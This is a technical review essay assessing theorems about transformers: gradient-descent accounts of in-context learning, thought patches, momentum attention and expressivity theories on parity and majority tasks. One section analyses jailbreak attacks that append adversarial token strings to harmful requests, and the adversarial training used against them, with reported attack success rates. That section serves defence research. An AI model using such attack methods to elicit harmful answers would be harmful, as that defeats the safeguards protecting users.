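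$$W_{i+1}=W_i-h\,\nabla L_i(W_i),\qquad L_i(W)=\operatorname{tr}(\Delta_i^\top W),\qquad \Delta_i=\frac{W_i-W_{i+1}}{h}$$

Here $h$ is the step size, equal to $1/\|A(x)\|^2$. The loss $L_i$ multiplies each entry of $W$ by the matching entry of $\Delta_i$ and adds up the results, so its gradient is $\Delta_i$. But $\Delta_i$ is just the step, rescaled and with its sign reversed, so any sequence can be written as a series of gradient steps in this way. For example, in the sequence 5, 2, 9 with a step size of 1, the move from 5 to 2 is a gradient step on the loss $3W$, and the move from 2 to 9 is a gradient step on the loss $-7W$. Each step has its own loss, and none of these losses has a minimum for the process to approach.

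Dherin and colleagues accept that any sequence of added updates can take this form, but reply that the informative part is the particular gradient, which depends on how much each new token changes the attention output. This is fair, since two networks can satisfy the same identity with very different patches, and a trained network's patches presumably contain something that a random network's don't. But then the explanation has to come from studying trained patches, for which the theorem provides only the notation.

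They offer some evidence of this sort. One piece is a derivation for linear attention with chosen weights. In linear attention, each context token adds its value $v_i$, multiplied by its score $k_i^\top q$, to the attention output. It therefore adds the following term to the patch:

$$\frac{(k_i^\top q)\;W v_i\,A(x)^\top}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

If the weights make $v_i$ a prediction error, as they do in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the patch contains the same errors as a gradient step on a regression problem. The link to learning comes from this choice of weights, so the derivation again has to assume that training selects suitable weights, which the general theorem did not need to assume.

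The other main piece of evidence is a comparison with fine-tuning. Dherin and colleagues trained a one-block transformer to do linear regression in context on two-dimensional inputs. They then gave it a new regression problem and fine-tuned only the matrix $W$, one example at a time. After each example, they compared the fine-tuned model's error on a test query with the patched model's. Averaged over 100 trials, both errors fell similarly as the number of examples grew.

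The theorem implies, however, that the patched model's error exactly equals the original model's error with the examples in its prompt. The comparison is therefore only between two learning curves, one for prompting and one for fine-tuning. Both methods learn a linear rule from the same examples, so both errors should fall, as would the error of least squares. Shen and colleagues found that the two curves are far apart in LLaMA.

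Dherin and colleagues also found that each additional token changed the patch less than the one before, and they compare this to gradient descent converging on a solution. A simpler explanation is that softmax attention takes a weighted average, and a new item moves an average less when the average already includes many. With equal weights, the 11th token moves the average by one eleventh of the distance between them, and the 51st by one fifty-first. An untrained network with roughly equal attention weights would show the same decline.

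### What the generality costs

The rank-one identity is easier to apply to deployed models than any gradient-descent theorem so far, because it holds for all weights. It also holds for softmax attention, dozens of layers and the architectures that companies use.

The rank-one identity can hold for any weights because it rules out almost nothing. It is compatible with any answer a language model could give, so no answer can support it as an account of learning. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues, by contrast, predicts particular answers, so Anwar and colleagues could test it on small GPT-2-style models, where it failed. Dherin and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may depend less on the details of attention than on the ability of feed-forward networks to turn changes in their input into changes in their weights. Every feed-forward network has that ability, so it can't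 explain why some models learn in context and others don't.

The patches could still be useful as measurements. Researchers could give a model several examples of a rule, fit one patch to a handful of queries, and test it on queries they held back. If the shared patch worked, the examples would have had an effect that carries over across queries, as a learned rule should. "Thought patches", which merge the patches for many tokens into one, are an attempt to build something like this shared patch. The test would need an untrained network as a baseline, because a context that added the same vector to every token would also pass.

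## Interventions derived from toy theorems

Researchers also use theorems about toy transformers to design changes to language models, such as weight edits (thought patches), training procedures (short adversarial training) and new kinds of attention (momentum attention). If a change improves a real model, they often count the improvement as evidence for the theorem. But each of these three interventions involves a step that its theorem doesn't cover, and the intervention may work because of that step.

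### Thought patches

The rank-one identity needs a new patch for every token, so it can't by itself store an instruction in a model permanently. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) merge the exact patches into one meant to work for all tokens.

They run the model on the same text with and without the instruction. For token $i$ they record the attention output without the instruction, $a_i$, and the difference that the instruction makes to it, $\delta_i$. An exact patch shifts the block's output by $\delta_i$ and changes the matrix $W$ so that $a_i$ produces an extra $W\delta_i$. The shared patch uses one vector and one matrix for all $n$ tokens:

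$$\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i,\qquad \Delta=\arg\min_M\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|Ma_i-W\delta_i\|^2$$

The identity's guarantee does not extend to these formulas. They give the best compromise in the least-squares sense, but that compromise can still be bad. Suppose each vector has a single entry, $W$ is 1, and two tokens have attention outputs of 1 and 2. If the instruction adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second, $M=1$ reproduces both shifts exactly. If it adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second, the average shift is 0 and the best $M$ is −0.2, which moves the first token in the wrong direction.

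With few examples, the opposite problem arises. Mazzawi and colleagues prove that the best matrix is unique only if the vectors $a_i$ span the whole space. They tested the method on Gemma 3 1B, whose vectors have 1,152 entries. For most tasks they used five or ten short examples, which contain a few hundred tokens at most. Many different matrices can then fit every training token equally well but may give different results on new tokens.

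Gemma required a further approximation because it has no bias to absorb the shift. Mazzawi and colleagues instead fold the shift into another matrix with a second least-squares fit. The exact version by Goldwaser and colleagues adjusts the multipliers in the final normalisation, but Mazzawi and colleagues leave them unchanged because they found that this worked well enough.

The patched model received no instruction, and its results varied by task:

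| Task | Full prompt | Thought patch |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits | 100% | 100% |
| French to English, single words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English, single words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Toxicity of rewritten comments (lower is better) | 6.7% | 6.22% |
| Similarity of the rewrites to reference rewrites | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| Recalling entries from an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

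For arithmetic, ten examples were enough to produce a patch that worked on new problems, though the score is the best of ten training steps on a test set of 20 problems. The original comments scored 90.5% for toxicity, so the patch's apparent advantage, 6.22% against 6.7%, is small and well within the margin of error. The patched model's rewrites were also less similar to the references, and a model can always lower toxicity by writing something bland that loses the point of the comment.

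Mazzawi and colleagues describe performance on the translation and capital-city tasks as "highly comparable to full prompting". That is fair for translation but not for capitals, where the patched model lost two fifths of its accuracy. Gemma's weights already encoded the capitals, so the patch only had to convey which question the user was asking.

The dictionary test shows the clearest failure. Mazzawi and colleagues computed the patch from questions with a few fixed wordings, such as asking what a given entry "equals". When they asked for the same entries in other words, accuracy fell:

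| Dictionary entries | Same wordings | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

The new wordings probably weren't much harder in themselves, because the patched model answered them perfectly for the smallest dictionaries. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the errors to overfitting to particular prompt structures, as one would expect when fitting so many weights to so few tokens. Still, 42.7% is far above the roughly 3% expected from guessing among 32 entries, so the patch had stored some of the dictionary in a form the model could use to answer differently worded questions.

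Exact patches for each token would have reproduced the prompted model's answers under any wording, so any loss in the patched model came from merging the patches and from the other approximations. The experiments therefore test those steps rather than the identity. The identity also doesn't imply that a change computed from ten sums will work on an eleventh, so the arithmetic result is an empirical finding about Gemma.

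It is less clear what the theorem added to existing practice. Researchers were already steering models by averaging the differences between activations with and without an instruction and adding the result back in. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, averaged attention outputs from several examples in a prompt and reported an average improvement of 10.2% when Llama-2 then answered queries without examples. Mazzawi and colleagues write that their derivation "justifies" such averaging. But the mean minimises the total squared distance to any set of vectors, including vectors unrelated to transformers, so the derivation is not evidence that averaging works.

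The more original part is the matrix, which lets the size and direction of the change depend on the token. The experiments don't test whether the matrix does better than a plain average, because they compare patched models with prompted ones.

### Short adversarial training

Attackers can sometimes get a language model to answer a harmful request by appending a string of specially chosen tokens. Developers can defend against this with adversarial training, in which they generate such attacks themselves and train the model to refuse anyway. Longer strings make stronger attacks but take more computation to generate. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue from a toy model that developers can protect a model against long strings by training it on short ones.

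The toy model is one linear attention layer that does linear regression. Its prompt contains $N$ ordinary examples, followed by $M$ examples whose inputs an attacker can each shift by a distance of up to $\epsilon$. Fu and colleagues train the layer on prompts with $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples and attack it with $M_{\text{test}}$. Building on the convergence proof by Zhang and colleagues, they calculate the trained weights and prove that, for inputs with $d$ dimensions,

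$$\text{error}\;\le\; O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The last term stays the same if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows as the square root of $M_{\text{test}}$, so if attacks become four times as long, training strings need only become twice as long.

The exponents follow from the formula for the trained weights. As in the theorem by Zhang and colleagues, the layer takes one gradient step on its prompt, and adversarial training makes that step smaller. With 20-dimensional inputs of unit variance, 100 ordinary examples and $\epsilon=\sqrt{20}$, the step size is 0.83 without adversarial training, 0.22 after training with 10 altered examples and 0.08 after training with 20. Adversarial training thus makes the layer more robust by making it rely less on everything in its prompt. An attack's effect on the prediction grows roughly in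 proportion to $M_{\text{test}}$, while the step size shrinks roughly as $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$, so the effect stays roughly constant when $M_{\text{train}}^2$ grows in proportion to $M_{\text{test}}$.

Even for the toy model, the theorem doesn't fully support the rule. Fu and colleagues couldn't solve for the worst possible attack exactly, so they trained the layer on a surrogate loss, a simpler formula that is never smaller than the true loss. The weights that minimise the surrogate may not minimise the true loss.

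The final result is also only an upper bound. Square-root growth is enough to keep the bound from rising, but the actual error could depend on the two lengths in some other way. The bound is also loose. For unit-variance inputs it is never below $2d$, whereas a layer that always outputs zero would have an error of $d/2$ under any attack, so the theorem can't show that the trained layer does better than that.

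The step from regression to language models is an analogy. Fu and colleagues point out that if each token is written as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, changing a token resembles shifting an input. Such a change always moves the vector by $\sqrt2$, however large the vocabulary, while the simplified bound assumes that $\epsilon$ grows as $\sqrt d$. They also acknowledge that a jailbreak is meant to produce a specific harmful answer, whereas their toy attack is only meant to make the prediction wrong. It may matter more that a language model should refuse a harmful request and still rely fully on its other prompts, so shrinking its response to every prompt would be a poor defence.

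The experiments are much better than the analogy. Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using strings of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with strings of 5 to 120 tokens. When the attack used the same method as training, its success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ in all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. Results for four other methods of generating strings were mixed:

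| Model | Method used in training | Four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.72, 0.58, 0.16, −0.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.26, 0.00, −0.07, −0.12 |

Some of the correlations are low because training had reduced the success rate of two kinds of attack to almost zero in most cases, leaving little variation to explain. For the other two kinds, Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack method may not generalise well to new ones. For Llama-3-8B, none of the other four correlations was statistically significant.

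Training on 20-token attack strings reduced the success rate of every string-based attack by at least 30%, even when the attack used strings of 120 tokens. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token strings. The models lost some general usefulness. An attack that rewrites the request instead of adding a string was harder to stop. Its success rate against Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token strings, and training on longer strings did not reduce it further.

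However, a positive correlation doesn't confirm the square root. Longer attacks are stronger and training on longer attacks gives more protection, so almost any ratio that rises with attack length and falls with the length used in training will correlate with the success rate. Fu and colleagues didn't compare their ratio with any other.

Their results for a larger model, Vicuna-13B, make a rough comparison possible. Without adversarial training, attacks on it succeeded at least 92% of the time. Afterwards, the success rates included:

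| Attack length in tokens | 5 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 5 tokens | 11% | 30% | 55% | 68% |
| Trained on 20 tokens | 12% | 11% | 6% | 7% |

Across all 16 published results for this model after training, the success rate has a correlation of 0.97 with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. Replacing the square root with a logarithm also gives 0.97, and using the attack length $M_{\text{test}}$ itself gives 0.90. The data can't distinguish between the first two rules, and even the third fits well. After training on 20 tokens, the success rate didn't rise with attack length.

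The choice of rule makes little difference at 120 tokens but a large one at longer lengths. Suppose that training on 20 tokens is just enough to stop attacks of 100 tokens. To stop attacks of 10,000 tokens, a developer would need to train on 40 tokens if the required training length grows with the logarithm of the attack length, 200 if it grows with the square root, and 2,000 if it grows in proportion. A developer who relied on the square root when proportion was correct would train on strings a tenth of the necessary length.

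The broader finding, that training on small attacks can protect against larger ones, rests on experiments rather than the theorem. Anwar and colleagues tested small GPT-2-style transformers trained on regression and found that training against attacks on three examples made them considerably more robust to attacks on seven. The one-layer theory had mispredicted how these models would answer under attack, so it can be wrong about a larger transformer even when training on small attacks protects that transformer.

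### Momentum attention

Ordinary gradient descent uses each gradient once. Gradient descent with momentum also keeps moving in the direction of earlier gradients, with their influence fading by a factor $\eta$ at every step, and this often speeds up training. Dai and colleagues had proposed that attention values act as gradients, so they tried giving attention momentum as well. They added a fading sum of earlier values to the normal output for token $t$:

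$$\text{output}_t=\text{attention}_t+\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\eta^{\,t-i}\,v_i$$

Hardly any of this follows from a proof. The algebra that relates attention to a weight update applies only without the softmax, and the new layer keeps the softmax. Dai and colleagues describe the rest as "by analogy".

The analogy is also inexact within the rewritten form of attention, where each example contributes its value times its key to the weight update. Momentum would apply to that whole product, so an example's influence would still depend on how well its key matched the query. The added sum leaves out the keys and weights each value only by how recent its token is.

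Momentum attention even reverses the order of importance, giving the most weight to the newest tokens, while momentum on fixed gradients gives the most weight to the oldest examples. With three fixed gradients and $\eta=0.5$, after three steps with momentum the oldest gradient has counted 1.75 times, the next 1.5 times and the newest once, because the older ones have had longer to act. The sum added in momentum attention gives the three values weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, from oldest to newest.

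Dai and colleagues nevertheless reported gains from momentum attention. They trained two models with 350 million weights, one with momentum attention and one without. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and accuracy on six tasks with up to 32 examples in the prompt.

| Measure | Standard attention | Momentum attention |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, 256 tokens | 19.50 | 19.37 |
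| Perplexity, 512 tokens | 16.87 | 16.73 |
| Perplexity, 1,024 tokens | 15.14 | 15.02 |
| Average accuracy on six tasks | 51.9% | 54.7% |

Perplexity improved by less than 1%, and accuracy rose on every task, by 0.3 to 6.3 percentage points. These comparisons are not fully independent, because they all use the same two models. If one model happened to train slightly better, it could easily have done better on all of them. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a series that compares model designs, warns that even for models with 1.3 billion weights, such results are "often dominated by noise and randomness".

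If the gain is real, a simpler explanation is that the added sum strengthens attention's preference for recent tokens. Dai and colleagues note this effect themselves, and earlier work had found such a preference helpful. The same part of *Physics of Language Models* introduces Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of its neighbours and improve transformers, linear attention and other designs. In Part 4.2 (2026), each Canon layer takes a learned weighted sum over the current token and the three before it, and using such layers throughout a transformer adds at most 0.15% to its number of weights. Canon layers don't rely on the idea that attention performs gradient descent. Momentum attention also gives each token easy access to its neighbours, so it may help for the same reason.

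Later work that borrows the idea of momentum mostly does not test it. Li and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues, dropped the softmax from their derivation. They then treated the difference between the vectors for successive examples as a gradient and applied momentum to it. But their 10.2% improvement came from averaging alone, before they added momentum.

*Momentum Attention* (Maitra, 2026) takes the same name from an analogy with physics, but its design adds to each query and key its difference from the previous token's. This emphasises changes between neighbouring tokens, whereas the other design's fading sum smooths them out. The two designs therefore do nearly opposite things, although to different parts of the layer. Maitra reports that a one-layer model recalled paired items with 83.4% accuracy, compared with 1.2% for standard attention, and attributes this to the layer's ability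 to compare preceding tokens directly. This explanation again involves neighbouring tokens, not gradient descent.

*Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (Ren, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant test. It proves that an attention layer can take a gradient step that lowers an energy function of the token's vector if the value matrix is a multiple of the combined query and key matrices and certain vectors have equal lengths. Trained layers needn't meet either condition. The paper's method applies momentum from layer to layer instead of from token to token, which fits the theory because each layer is one gradient step.

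The experiments used models with 30 to 160 million weights. Training converged faster with momentum than with standard attention, and faster still with Nesterov's method, a refinement of momentum that computes the gradient at an estimated next position. Optimisation theory predicts that order, so this is better evidence than a single improvement would be.

Ren and colleagues also built a version based on Newton's method, which uses curvature and often needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. It consistently did worse than standard attention. They attribute this to a complicated term that may be hard to train, and a simplified version roughly matched the standard layer. That explanation is reasonable, but if the success of the version based on Nesterov's method counts as evidence for the theory, this failure should count as some evidence against it. Momentum between layers also gives later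 layers additional access to what earlier ones computed, which might help whether or not the network is minimising an energy.

### When success supports the theorem

People once drained marshes because they wrongly blamed malaria on bad air. Malaria declined because draining the marshes removed places where mosquitoes bred.

How much a success should raise confidence in a theory depends on how likely the success would have been without it:

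$$\frac{P(\text{theory}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{not theory}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{P(\text{theory})}{P(\text{not theory})}\times\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{theory})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{not theory})}$$

Suppose someone gives the theory behind momentum attention a 50% chance of being right. They expect the added sum to improve the model 80% of the time if the theory is right, and 60% of the time if it is wrong, because mixing neighbouring tokens is useful anyway. Seeing an improvement should raise their confidence only to 57%. If researchers try several changes and publish the one that works, the 60% figure moves closer to 100%, and the published success is even weaker evidence for the theory.

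A successful intervention is stronger evidence for a theory when rival theories don't predict the same result. For momentum attention, one could compare the fading sum with a version whose weights follow from the momentum equations, and with an ordinary learned average of neighbouring tokens. If the version derived from the equations performed best, the gradient-descent interpretation would gain real support. For thought patches, one could compare the full patch with the averaged vector alone. Even if the full patch performed better, the result would support the recipe more than the identity, which is true regardless of how Gemma behaves.

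Short adversarial training offers the best opportunity for a test, because its theory makes a quantitative prediction. Researchers could extend the attacks to thousands of tokens and find, for each attack length, the shortest training strings that keep the attack success rate below a fixed level. If the required training length doubled each time the attack length quadrupled, that would be evidence against both a linear and a logarithmic relationship between the two lengths.

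Even then, a mechanism other than the toy model's could be producing the square root. In the toy model, the layer becomes robust by taking a smaller step on its whole prompt. Researchers could check whether adversarial training makes a language model less responsive to every part of its prompt or only to the attack. If the model becomes less responsive only to the attack, the toy model's mechanism does not explain the exponent, even though the theorem predicted it correctly.

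The experiments by Fu and colleagues directly support using short adversarial training against attacks like those they tested, so a developer can use it for that purpose without settling these questions. The theorem matters for protection against attacks much longer than 120 tokens, where the existing tests don't show which rule to follow.

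## Theorems about what transformers can compute

The gradient-descent theorems concern how a transformer might learn from its prompt. Other theorems cover which tasks a transformer can do at all. Most of these are about expressivity, meaning what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. People cite these theorems to explain why language models fail at problems that look simple.

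Two tasks on strings of ones and zeros illustrate most of the differences between the theories. The majority task is to decide whether more than half of the bits are ones, and the parity task is to decide whether the number of ones is odd. For 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, both answers are yes. If the last bit changes to 1, the majority answer is still yes, but the parity answer becomes no. Changing any single bit always changes the parity answer.

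### What each kind of attention allows

The results depend heavily on how the theorist simplifies attention. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual alternatives to softmax: hard attention, where each head reads only the highest-scoring position, and average-hard attention, where each head averages over the positions that tie for the highest score.

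Transformers with hard attention can compute neither parity nor majority on strings of every length. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), Michael Hahn proved this for parity by fixing a small fraction of the bits so that the heads attend to them. The output then depends on almost none of the other bits, and flipping a bit it doesn't depend on changes the parity but not the output. Later work showed that hard-attention transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length. AC⁰ contains neither majority nor parity.

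Uniform attention gives every token the same weight, so it can compute the average of the bits, which is the fraction of ones. This makes majority easy. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, describe a transformer with one layer and one head that compares this fraction with a half. Parity is much harder to read from an average because, in a string of 100 bits, the right answer switches 100 times as the fraction rises from 0 to 1.

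Threshold gates, which output 1 if at least $k$ of their inputs are 1, can compute parity. For four bits, a circuit can use one gate for each $k$ from 1 to 4, adding the outputs for odd $k$ and subtracting those for even $k$. Three ones give 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, and two ones give 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0. Adding threshold gates to AC⁰ gives the class TC⁰, which contains both parity and majority. Softmax transformers stay within TC⁰ if their numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the input. With fixed precision they are within AC⁰, so they can't compute majority at every length either. For instance, a head that keeps eight binary digits of its average can't distinguish 501 ones in 1,000 from 500.

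### What a bound does and doesn't rule out

The TC⁰ result is an upper bound. It shows that no such transformer can solve a problem outside TC⁰ at every length, but it doesn't show that one can solve every problem inside it. The parity circuit above needs another gate for each additional bit, whereas a transformer has to handle longer strings with the same weights. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) discusses tasks that are all in TC⁰ and that transformers could in principle express, but trained transformers handle longer inputs much better on some of these tasks than on others.

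To show that a transformer can solve a problem, someone has to construct one that does. One idea for parity is to let position $i$ check whether the string contains exactly $i$ ones. Only one position finds a match, and a second layer reads off whether that position is odd or even. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. It needs position information that depends on the string's length, and layer normalisation to amplify a signal that fades as strings get longer. Kozachinskiy and colleagues removed both requirements with a four-layer softmax transformer, and proved that one layer cannot recognise parity.

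An impossibility theorem may not rule out success at the input lengths people use. Real models add a small constant in layer normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no transformer with such a constant can compute any non-constant yes-or-no function of bit strings at every length with a fixed margin of confidence. The result applies to both parity and majority, yet small transformers easily learn majority on 256 bits.

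### Seven theories on the same tasks

Altabaa and colleagues turned seven theories into predictions of "easy" or "hard" for the same tasks, and proved new results where the literature had left gaps. Majority and parity alone separate most of the theories:

| Theory | How it models a transformer | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Hard attention to earlier tokens, without periodic counting | Hard | Hard |
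| AC⁰ | Hard attention in both directions, as AND, OR and NOT circuits | Hard | Hard |
| TC⁰ | Softmax attention, as threshold circuits | Easy | Easy |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier tokens, using uniform attention | Easy | Hard |
| MPC | Machines that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds | Easy | Easy |
| BAPO | A fixed amount of information passing from earlier to later tokens | Hard | Easy |
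| Sensitivity | Whether training can find functions that depend on many bits | Easy | Hard |

Sensitivity is the only theory of learnability in the list. The massively parallel computation (MPC) and bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) models limit communication but allow unlimited computation at each position.

The full suite has 19 tasks. Besides majority and parity, it includes checking whether any or all bits are ones, looking up the symbol at a given position, combining a few hidden bits, adding binary numbers, tracking nested brackets and finding paths in graphs. In the k-hop tasks, the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moves to the symbol after it, as an induction head does, and repeats this $k$ times.

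Altabaa and colleagues ran three experiments:

- They trained four-layer transformers from scratch on inputs of one size, from 8 to 256, with between 256 and 65,536 examples, and tested them on new inputs of that size.
- They trained transformers on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. Success on inputs longer than those in training is called length generalisation. They tried 27 combinations of model size and method of encoding position.
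- They gave five pretrained models a description of the task, three worked examples and a new input of size 8 to 128. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning was off, because the seven theories describe a single pass through the network.

A task counted as easy if a model scored 90% at the largest size, on a scale where the best constant answer scores 0% and a perfect model scores 100%. For parity, this means answering 95% of the questions correctly. The rules were also generous in that one successful training run out of five was enough, as was one successful pretrained model.

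The table shows how many outcomes each theory predicted correctly. The last row gives the score for always predicting "hard", which is this report's calculation from the outcomes that Altabaa and colleagues published. A recount of their predictions and outcomes gives the same totals for the seven theories.

| Prediction | Small models, same size (19 tasks) | Small models, longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
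|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP is clearly informative about small transformers. In the first experiment, it identified six of the eight tasks they learned and wrongly called only one other task easy. No theory predicted the results for pretrained models as well as always answering "hard" would have. These models solved only the tasks of checking for any or all ones and finding an edge in a list. They solved one of the five tested tasks that C-RASP called easy.

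The "hard" predictions were more accurate than the "easy" ones partly because most outcomes were hard. Pooling the seven theories gives the following comparison, also calculated from their published outcomes:

| | "Hard" predictions correct | Tasks that were hard | "Easy" predictions correct | Tasks that were easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, same size | 34 of 40 (85%) | 58% | 47 of 83 (57%) | 42% |
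| Pretrained models | 38 of 40 (95%) | 88% | 11 of 69 (16%) | 12% |

Both kinds of prediction were informative about small models but barely informative about pretrained ones. But the third experiment had only two successes to predict, so it could hardly have shown that any theory predicts well. A fairer test would include more tasks that pretrained models can do.

The comparison is also harsh on TC⁰ in particular, because Altabaa and colleagues counted every task in the class as an "easy" prediction, which the upper bound does not imply. But people who cite a theory often read it this way, and that reading was right for only 8 of 17 tasks in the first experiment.

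### The right prediction for the wrong reason

Four theories correctly predicted that small transformers would fail at parity. Three of them, star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP, predicted this because the transformers they model can't compute parity. But softmax transformers can, and the failure began on strings of eight bits. There are only 256 such strings, so a network could memorise the answers, and no theorem about arbitrarily long strings could explain a failure at that length. Even with 65,536 training examples, about 256 copies of each string, accuracy on the training data was between 49.7% and 59.1%, so the obstacle was training.

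The fourth theory, Sensitivity, comes closer to an explanation. The average sensitivity of a function is the number of input bits that would change its answer if flipped, averaged over all strings. For 101 bits, it is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority, where a single bit matters only when the vote is nearly tied. Hahn and Rofin prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that if a transformer computes a function whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, tiny random changes to its weights substantially change its answers on long inputs. The right weights are therefore isolated, so training has to find them almost exactly. In their experiments, this fragility grew steadily with length for parity but hardly changed for majority.

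Hahn and Rofin's theorem describes the weights around a solution, not the path training takes, and it applies in the limit of long inputs, so it doesn't explain why training would fail on eight bits. They report 39 training runs that succeeded on parity with 25 bits. They trained a different kind of transformer and discarded the runs that didn't converge, so these successes don't contradict the failure that Altabaa and colleagues found at eight bits. But that failure must depend partly on the training procedure, which used 2,048 steps and a constant learning rate.

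Kövér and colleagues go further than Hahn and Rofin and describe some functions as provably unlearnable. They show that, for long enough inputs, the weights that compute parity have zero volume in the space of possible weights, so random starting weights will almost surely not compute it. The same holds for the parity of two fixed bits, however long the rest of the string. Altabaa and colleagues nevertheless trained small transformers to compute two-bit parity on inputs of up to 256 bits, although at most one run in 25 succeeded at each input length from 64 bits upwards. Training moves the weights away from their starting values, and a solution for 256 bits needn't work for every length.

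Finding an edge in a graph is another task where training was the obstacle, since the architecture could evidently do the lookup. Small transformers failed when they were trained with only a yes-or-no label for the whole graph. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list of edges and labelled each edge as a match or not, similar models learned the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%.

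### Predicting success on longer inputs

C-RASP's best-known use is to predict length generalisation. A C-RASP program can count how many earlier tokens satisfy a condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. To check a string of brackets of one type, the program verifies that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end. Such a program works on inputs of any length and can be translated into transformer weights.

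*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that an idealised learner will succeed on longer inputs if the task has a C-RASP program. This learner chooses the simplest transformer that fits every input up to a given length. Ordinary training offers no such guarantee, but the theorem's predictions have matched experiments well. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested them on regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Transformers handled much longer strings when the language had a C-RASP program, and their accuracy quickly collapsed when it didn't.

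Altabaa and colleagues' results are less favourable. Two of C-RASP's three wrong predictions about longer inputs were that bracket tasks with limited depth would be easy. The scoring may partly explain these results. At size 256, a model had to give the exact set of permitted next tokens at 513 positions, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. If mistakes were independent, 90% accuracy would require an error rate of at most about one in 5,000 positions.

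The third error was on the one-hop task. According to C-RASP, the task should be hard, but 5 of the 27 combinations produced a model that succeeded at size 256. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to C-RASP's inability to search for a particular token, since it can only count. They prove that this can make a C-RASP program much larger than a transformer for the same task. In their example, a prompt lists $2^m$ keys, each with a value, and then asks for the value of one key. A single softmax head can answer with vectors of $m+2$ numbers, while any C-RASP program needs at least about $2^m/m$ separate counts. For $m = 20$, that is 22 numbers against more than 52,000 counts. This doesn't contradict earlier theorems that C-RASP and fixed-precision transformers can recognise the same languages, because those theorems don't take size into account.

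Some of the mismatch may also arise because the version of C-RASP in the comparison assumes no position encoding, while the models that succeeded at the one-hop task used relative position encodings. The choice of encoding generally mattered a great deal. On the task with one type of bracket and unlimited depth, small transformers failed in the first experiment, but one run without position encodings generalised to size 256 in the second. A task can therefore appear "hard" because the experimenters didn't try the right design.

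Developers also can't generally use the theory to work out how long the training inputs need to be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalisation its authors know of, but cites a proof that no algorithm can calculate the required length for every C-RASP program.

### Why pretrained models fail on different tasks

Small transformers learned to compute majority, look up a position and do one-hop retrieval. The pretrained models failed all three tasks at size 128, but they could find edges in graphs, which the small models couldn't learn to do from yes-or-no answers. Both kinds of model are transformers, so a theory of the architecture alone can't explain the difference. Altabaa and colleagues suggest tokenisation, training data and the training procedure as causes, but didn't test them separately.

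The format of the tasks may explain this. In the lookup task, a small transformer received the requested position as a single token with its own learned vector, and had thousands of examples from which to learn which place in the string that token referred to. A pretrained model received text like "Query position: 97" and had to work out which of the 128 letters that was, which amounts to counting. In the graph task, the pretrained model only had to find a line of text that matched the query, and pretraining on documents and code provides many examples of that.

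The majority task also required precision, because the strings were random and so most were close to a tie. At size 128, a model that guessed when the number of ones was 63, 64 or 65, and otherwise answered correctly, would score about 78% on the normalised scale and count as a failure. Some of the pretrained models' failures may therefore reflect a lack of precision rather than an inability to aggregate information.

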